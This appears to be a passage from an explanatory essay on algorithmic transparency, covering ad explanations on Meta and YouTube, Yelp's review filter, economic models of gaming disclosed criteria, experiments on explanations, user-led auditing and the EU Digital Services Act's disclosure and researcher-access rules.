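In interviews with 36 of the participants, many said they wanted to check a suspicion, such as that their phone was listening to their conversations. Others hoped to find out which data to delete to make an ad stop. Some people did not want an explanation because they felt sure they knew the reason, and some because they felt powerless to change anything. One person who felt powerless said that companies were "gonna do it anyways". A standard sentence about age and interests would be of little use to any of these people.

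### What Meta and Google show now

Facebook's owner, Meta, rebuilt its ad explanations in 2023. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023), the company's announcement, describes the new version as a summary, organised by topic, of how a person's activity on and off Meta's services may inform the machine-learning models that choose ads. Meta extended it to Instagram's main feed later that year and to its short videos, Reels, in April 2025. Users still have to open a menu on the ad to find it. A Gizmodo reporter who tried the tool found categories for frequent travellers and for people whose friends had birthdays coming up. Participants in the 2018 study had seen both categories and had liked the one for frequent travellers much better.

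The most detailed recent evidence comes from Germany, where the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain ads. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) analysed explanations that volunteers' browsers collected up to March 2025. It classed an explanation as precise if it included a concrete value, such as an age range or a named topic, and as broad if it contained only a phrase like "your activity".

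| Platform | Precise explanations |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% |
| Facebook | 98.6% |
| X | 76.8% |
| YouTube (owned by Google) | about 1% |

By this measure, Meta now gives users much of the specificity that the 2018 participants asked for, and Google gives them very little. But the measure does not cover completeness. An explanation that gave only one of four true reasons would still count as precise, so the fault that Andreou and colleagues found could persist on a platform that scores nearly 100%.

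On YouTube, Benzaamia and colleagues also tested whether explanations left things out. They made the same searches, such as for car rental, from four newly created profiles with different privacy settings, and found 11 ads that all four received. Explanations for the profile with personalisation and search history switched on included search terms as a factor. Those for profiles with these settings off, or with no account, mentioned only the time of day and general location. If the searches triggered the ads for all four profiles, as the researchers infer, the more private profiles received less complete explanations.

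Benzaamia and colleagues compared 38,011 of Facebook's own ad explanations from 2017 to 2025. They found that since 2023, Meta has separated what the advertiser chose from what its systems inferred, but it has dropped details such as employer and education and says less about where the data came from. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2024), Burgess, Carah and colleagues used data from Australia and found that Meta's explanations do not always match how its system works.

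Targeted ads are difficult to explain partly because targeting has changed. Castleman and Korolova describe a shift at Meta towards AI systems that find an audience without detailed criteria from the advertiser. With these systems, there may be no short list of attributes to disclose. Three Meta engineers, Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, write that the models are extremely complex and make unintuitive connections. A topic such as "travel" can be a fair summary of someone's activity without being the reason a model picked one ad over another.

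The data used to target ads also keep changing. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise ads, and that it would notify users beforehand. Christy Harris, its privacy and data-policy manager, said people had already assumed this was happening (Fortune, 2025). By Harris's account, that assumption had been wrong. An ordinary ad explanation could not have corrected it, because it lists some of the data a company used but not the data it did not use.

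## Whether disclosure to users makes companies accountable

In their 2019 paper, Eslami and colleagues distinguish between telling people that an algorithm exists, telling them how it operates, and showing business owners the proposed pair of ratings. They recommend a different degree of openness for each of these three kinds of disclosure.

Eslami and her co-authors want Yelp to disclose that it filters reviews, but warn that a subtle signal may not be enough. Facebook let users choose between "top stories" and "most recent" posts, which implied that an algorithm picked the top ones, yet many people still did not realise the algorithm existed. A clear notice might also discourage reviewers, so they suggest that Yelp explain why it needs a filter too.

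They are more cautious about transparency in operation. An interface can rarely convey everything a complicated algorithm does, trying to do so may confuse people, and cheats could also use the explanation. Transparency in impact avoids most of these problems, because Yelp could show the owner of Ruth's café both ratings without revealing any of the filter's criteria.

Some Yelp users wanted more than information. Seven thought Yelp should add human judgement to the filter, and a forum user proposed a button that would send a filtered review to a person. One interviewee said that YouTube tells people when it restricts something of theirs so that they can contest it. A company is accountable in this sense if it has to answer for its decisions and correct the wrong ones, which none of the three kinds of disclosure guarantees.

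### The case for secrecy

Yelp argues that it should keep its filter's criteria secret because fraudsters who knew them would meet them. A forum user compared publishing the criteria to installing a security system and "posting the PIN on the front door". A business that sells fake reviews could build accounts with the right number of reviews, of the right length and spaced at the right intervals. Someone who just wants to say something nice about a café would probably never read the criteria. Publishing them would therefore help dishonest reviewers more than honest ones, and would harm the customers they misled and the cafés whose competitors had bought fake reviews.

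Other companies face this problem too. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They note that the company behind America's FICO credit scores keeps its exact formula secret for this reason, and that Google keeps changing its search ranking.

Preventing fraud is a poor justification for the display that Eslami and colleagues criticised. If Yelp told reviewers immediately which reviews it had filtered, even without giving reasons, a cheat could post twenty versions of a fake review and learn from the ones that survived. But cheats could already do this by logging out and checking which reviews were visible. The display was most likely to mislead people who had no reason to suspect a filter.

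The argument is even weaker against transparency in impact. Filtered reviews are public, so anyone can calculate what a café's rating would be if they were counted. Yelp would still have a good reason to show that rating only to the owner, since showing it publicly would give fake reviews back some of their influence.

The case for secrecy is strongest for operation. But the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that even there, blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming are overblown, and that disclosure can often be designed to benefit society.

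### When a company gains from openness

Wang and colleagues go further and show that a company can profit from publishing its criteria even if everybody games them. In their model, a firm wants to hire talented applicants but cannot observe talent directly, so its algorithm relies on two features. One is causal, meaning that it makes people better at the job, as education might. The other is correlational, meaning that it tends to go with talent but does not improve performance, as in their example of wearing glasses.

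Applicants can change both features. Getting an education is hard, though less so for the talented, while putting on glasses is easy. While the algorithm is secret, applicants know that education counts but cannot guess which of many trivial features the firm also uses. When the firm publishes its criteria, everyone copies the trivial feature and it stops being informative. Talented people who had relied on it must now get the education to stand out.

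These illustrative numbers were chosen to satisfy the model's assumptions. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs that pay 10 each. Half are strong workers, who produce 16, and half are weak, who produce nothing. Training adds 4 to anyone's output and costs a strong applicant 5 and a weak one 12. The algorithm has found that 40 of the 50 strong applicants wear glasses, compared with 10 of the 50 weak ones.

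| | Criteria secret | Criteria published |
|---|---|---|
| People who train | nobody | 50 strong |
| People hired | 40 strong, 10 weak | 50 strong |
| Output minus wages | 640 − 500 = 140 | 1,000 − 500 = 500 |
| Strong applicants' total gain | 400 | 250 |
| Weak applicants' total gain | 100 | 0 |

Under secrecy, nobody trains. A strong applicant already has an 80% chance of a job paying 10, which is worth 8 on average, and would have only 5 left after paying for training, even if it guaranteed the job. After publication, everyone wears glasses. The firm would lose money by hiring all 100 applicants, so it hires only those with training. Strong applicants pay for training, but weak ones don't because it costs them more than the job pays. The firm's profit more than triples, and both groups of applicants are worse off.

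The result depends on the cost of training. If it cost strong applicants 11, nobody would train, the firm could no longer tell applicants apart, and its profit would fall from 140 to zero. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm gains from openness, applicants lose, and vice versa. The firm and applicants can both gain if training is moderately expensive and both groups of applicants take it. A firm can have more reason to give up a good clue than a poor one, because a good clue that stays secret gives talented people less reason to train.

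In the model, openness helps the firm only because the costly feature is valuable in itself and harder for unsuitable people to acquire. Detail in a Yelp review might once have met both conditions, since readers want it and someone who has eaten a meal can describe it more easily than someone who hasn't. Now that software can write plausible reviews, the second condition is doubtful. Yelp might do better to publish a criterion that is hard to fake, such as proof of a visit. The model also compares secrecy only with complete disclosure of the features and the hiring rule, so its results do not cover the effects of a simple notice or a second rating.

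But it does help explain who benefits when people write for the algorithm. If Ruth spends half an hour adding photographs and detail, Yelp gets a better review and she gets, at most, the visibility she thought she already had. Klenk, of Delft University of Technology, describes a related criticism by other scholars that disclosure can make behaviour that benefits an algorithm's operators seem normal, and may amount to manipulation when it exploits the vulnerabilities of people with much less power.

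### What explanations do for the people being judged

Experiments on explanations have mostly measured how people feel or behave, which is easier than measuring whether a company has become more accountable. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is an early example. He got the idea from a university class where some students had harsher graders than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment, then got upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades.

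Kizilcec tested this on 103 people taking an online course, who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade for how harsh and how accurate the graders tended to be. Kizilcec randomly assigned participants to receive their grade with no explanation of the adjustment, with a short explanation, or with the explanation plus the individual grades and how the algorithm had changed them. He then combined their answers to a set of questions into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted people as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received.

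| Information given | Trust, disappointed | Trust, others |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The short explanation closed the gap in trust between the two groups, but the extra data reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the figures confused people or reminded them of the disappointing result. The study was small, with 30 to 39 people in each condition and only some of them disappointed, so the exact pattern needs replication. Still, the result is a reason not to use trust to measure accountability. The people with the most material for checking their grades trusted the system least when the grade disappointed them, and a company that wanted only to keep them happy would have withheld that material.

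Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues ran eight studies for *From Opacity to Transparency* on job interviews in which candidates record video answers for a person or an AI to assess later. In the first main experiment, some of the 466 participants were told that a human would evaluate them, and the rest that an AI would. Some of the AI group also read what the AI would assess, how and why. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had deceived the evaluator, for instance by inventing accomplishments.

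Candidates facing an unexplained AI reported about 0.45 points more deception on a seven-point scale, and a larger rise in stress, than those facing a human, according to the appendix to *From Opacity to Transparency*. Explaining the AI nearly eliminated both differences. The pattern held among 398 people applying for a real writing job that paid $50. Adding the same kind of explanation to interviews with a human evaluator made no significant difference. Deception was rare throughout the job study, averaging 1.5 out of 7, so there was little for the explanation to reduce.

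These candidates bluffed less when they knew more, the opposite of what the gaming argument predicts. But each candidate recorded only one interview, whereas a seller of fake reviews can try hundreds of times and has no anxiety that an explanation could relieve.

In the second main experiment, the researchers gave the interview recordings to 932 evaluators, half of whom also saw a score from the interview platform's AI. This score supposedly measured traits such as politeness and trustworthiness from facial expressions. Candidates who had faced the unexplained AI, the group that admitted the most deception, averaged 61.4 out of 100, while the other two groups averaged about 56.8. Evaluators who saw the AI scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgement, although the scores did not distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones.

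Telling candidates about the AI therefore improved their experience and their honesty, but didn't make its scores better at detecting deception. A candidate could find the explanation clear and reassuring and still lose the job because an evaluator relied on a poor score. No candidate had the evidence needed to discover this problem, which was a large set of candidates' scores and a separate measure of those candidates' honesty.

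### What an outsider needs

Yelp's critics had the same difficulty, because they could not tell from one owner's reviews whether refusing to advertise affected which reviews were filtered. Publishing the filter's code would not necessarily settle the question either. An outsider could learn more from a list of filtered reviews, the dates when their status changed, and a record of which businesses paid Yelp and when.

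Eslami and colleagues struggled to get even a small part of this. They first tried to build ReVeal with Yelp's official API to comply with its terms of service, but the API left out filtered reviews, so they had to collect those from public web pages. Yelp then stopped them from recruiting participants through its messages. The company may have had ordinary reasons for both restrictions. A rule against unsolicited messages, for example, protects users from spam. Even so, a company under suspicion controlled much of what the people studying it could access. Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the filter could not check their results against the real one.

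In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object that people can see a system and still have no power over it. If a company doesn't change after a disclosure, the disclosure may only make people cynical. Ananny and Crawford also warn that organisations can hide important facts among a mass of others, and that transparency can burden individuals with finding, interpreting and acting on information.

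One business owner complained on the Yelp forums that owners "can't opt out, can't delete" their pages. If Yelp showed that owner both ratings, the owner would see any loss but have no new way to reverse it. Disclosure can still be useful, because people can rarely contest a decision they do not know about. Whether it leads to a correction depends on what else exists, such as an appeal, a regulator, or a competitor that customers can move to.

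### Users as auditors

Eslami and colleagues propose giving users a larger part in the checking. They describe the Yelp forums as a collective audit, in which people compared filtered reviews, proposed theories and argued over exceptions without any researcher organising them. Because the forums were on Yelp itself, other users could find them, reply and correct one another, which a complaint inside a single review would not have allowed.

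They also propose a version of the "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders who report security flaws and protects them from prosecution under anti-hacking laws. A platform could reward users who report bias. The legal protection matters because testing a website can break its terms of service. Companies might learn of problems they had not thought to look for, such as the harm filtering does to a tradesperson with three reviews.

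*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea two years later by studying several cases in which users discovered harmful algorithmic behaviour during ordinary use. In the best-known case, people noticed that Twitter's software cropped photographs to show white faces and cut out Black ones. They posted test images, built on one another's results and looked for counter-evidence. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but missed the problem.

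Shen and colleagues say such audits can have four phases: someone notices a problem, others become aware of it, they form and test hypotheses, and ideally the company fixes it. They suggest supporting users with incentives and with guidance from the community, experts, software and the organisation responsible. They argue that users' varied backgrounds can fill gaps in a professional team's knowledge. In an earlier study they cite, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that described images, then learned after releasing it that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

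Yelp, another of their cases, is much harder for users to test than Twitter. Anyone could give Twitter a new photograph and see the result at once, but a café owner cannot turn down a Yelp salesperson, record what happens to her reviews, and then repeat the same month having said yes. Shen and colleagues describe business owners as coming together "to verify" the filter's bias against businesses that did not advertise. But the owners only suspected this bias, and the comparison of advertisers with non-advertisers described earlier found no evidence of it as a general policy.

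User audits also cannot establish how common a problem is. People post when something has gone wrong, so a hundred complaints could mean that a thousand businesses were affected, or only a hundred. The people who complain most may not be the worst affected, and those who do not notice that an algorithm has harmed them will not take part. Such audits help investigators decide where to look, but investigators then need a representative sample and the company's records to measure the problem and find its cause.

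Eslami now applies the approach to generative AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes WeAudit, a platform she is developing with Wesley Hanwen Deng, Ken Holstein, Jason Hong and others. Users compare a system's outputs and report biases or harms in more detail than a thumbs-down button allows. She reasons that a small group of experts can't anticipate everything people use these systems for, from bedtime stories to slide decks. Preliminary findings suggest that non-experts are particularly good at spotting problems because they know how the systems are used.

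Generative AI resembles Twitter's cropping more than Yelp's filter, since users can enter a prompt, change one word and try again. The team wants to pay people for this work to avoid exploiting volunteers, without requiring the technical skills that security bounties do. Payment will produce more examples of failure, though people looking for failures cannot show how often ordinary users encounter them. Carnegie Mellon University also acknowledges limits to what users can do alone. In the next phase, AI systems will help with the auditing while humans still make the main decisions, and the team is working with eBay on AI-written product descriptions. In such a partnership, the company can act directly on what users find or choose not to.

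### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, makes some disclosures compulsory. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts the visibility of a user's post because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to handle complaints, and forbids them to decide those complaints by software alone. These articles provide much of what Yelp users asked for. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken Article 17 by restricting a user's visibility without properly telling him why.

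Article 17 is less certain to cover Ruth's review, because Yelp also filters reviews it merely rates as less useful, and a short review breaks no rule. The article exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so large sellers of fake reviews should not be able to use it to learn why Yelp filtered their reviews.

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users who is behind each ad, the main parameters that determined who would see it, and how to change those parameters where possible. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the most significant criteria they use to recommend or rank content, and why those criteria matter more than others. Neither article requires a platform to publish code or exact weights, which concedes part of the argument for secrecy. The wording also permits unhelpful answers, as Google's vague explanations on YouTube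 in Germany suggest.

Article 40 instead lets approved outside researchers request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they are studying risks to society. Rules that took effect in October 2025 set out the procedure. The article also entitles researchers to data that is already public on those platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million. The Commission found that X's public ad archive was inadequate, that the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data, and that the design of its blue "verified" badge was misleading. The first two grounds concern outside scrutiny.

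The Commission had not designated Yelp as a very large platform by then, so a researcher would have had no right under Article 40 to see Yelp's records. This includes a researcher who wanted to test whether the filter penalized businesses for refusing to advertise.
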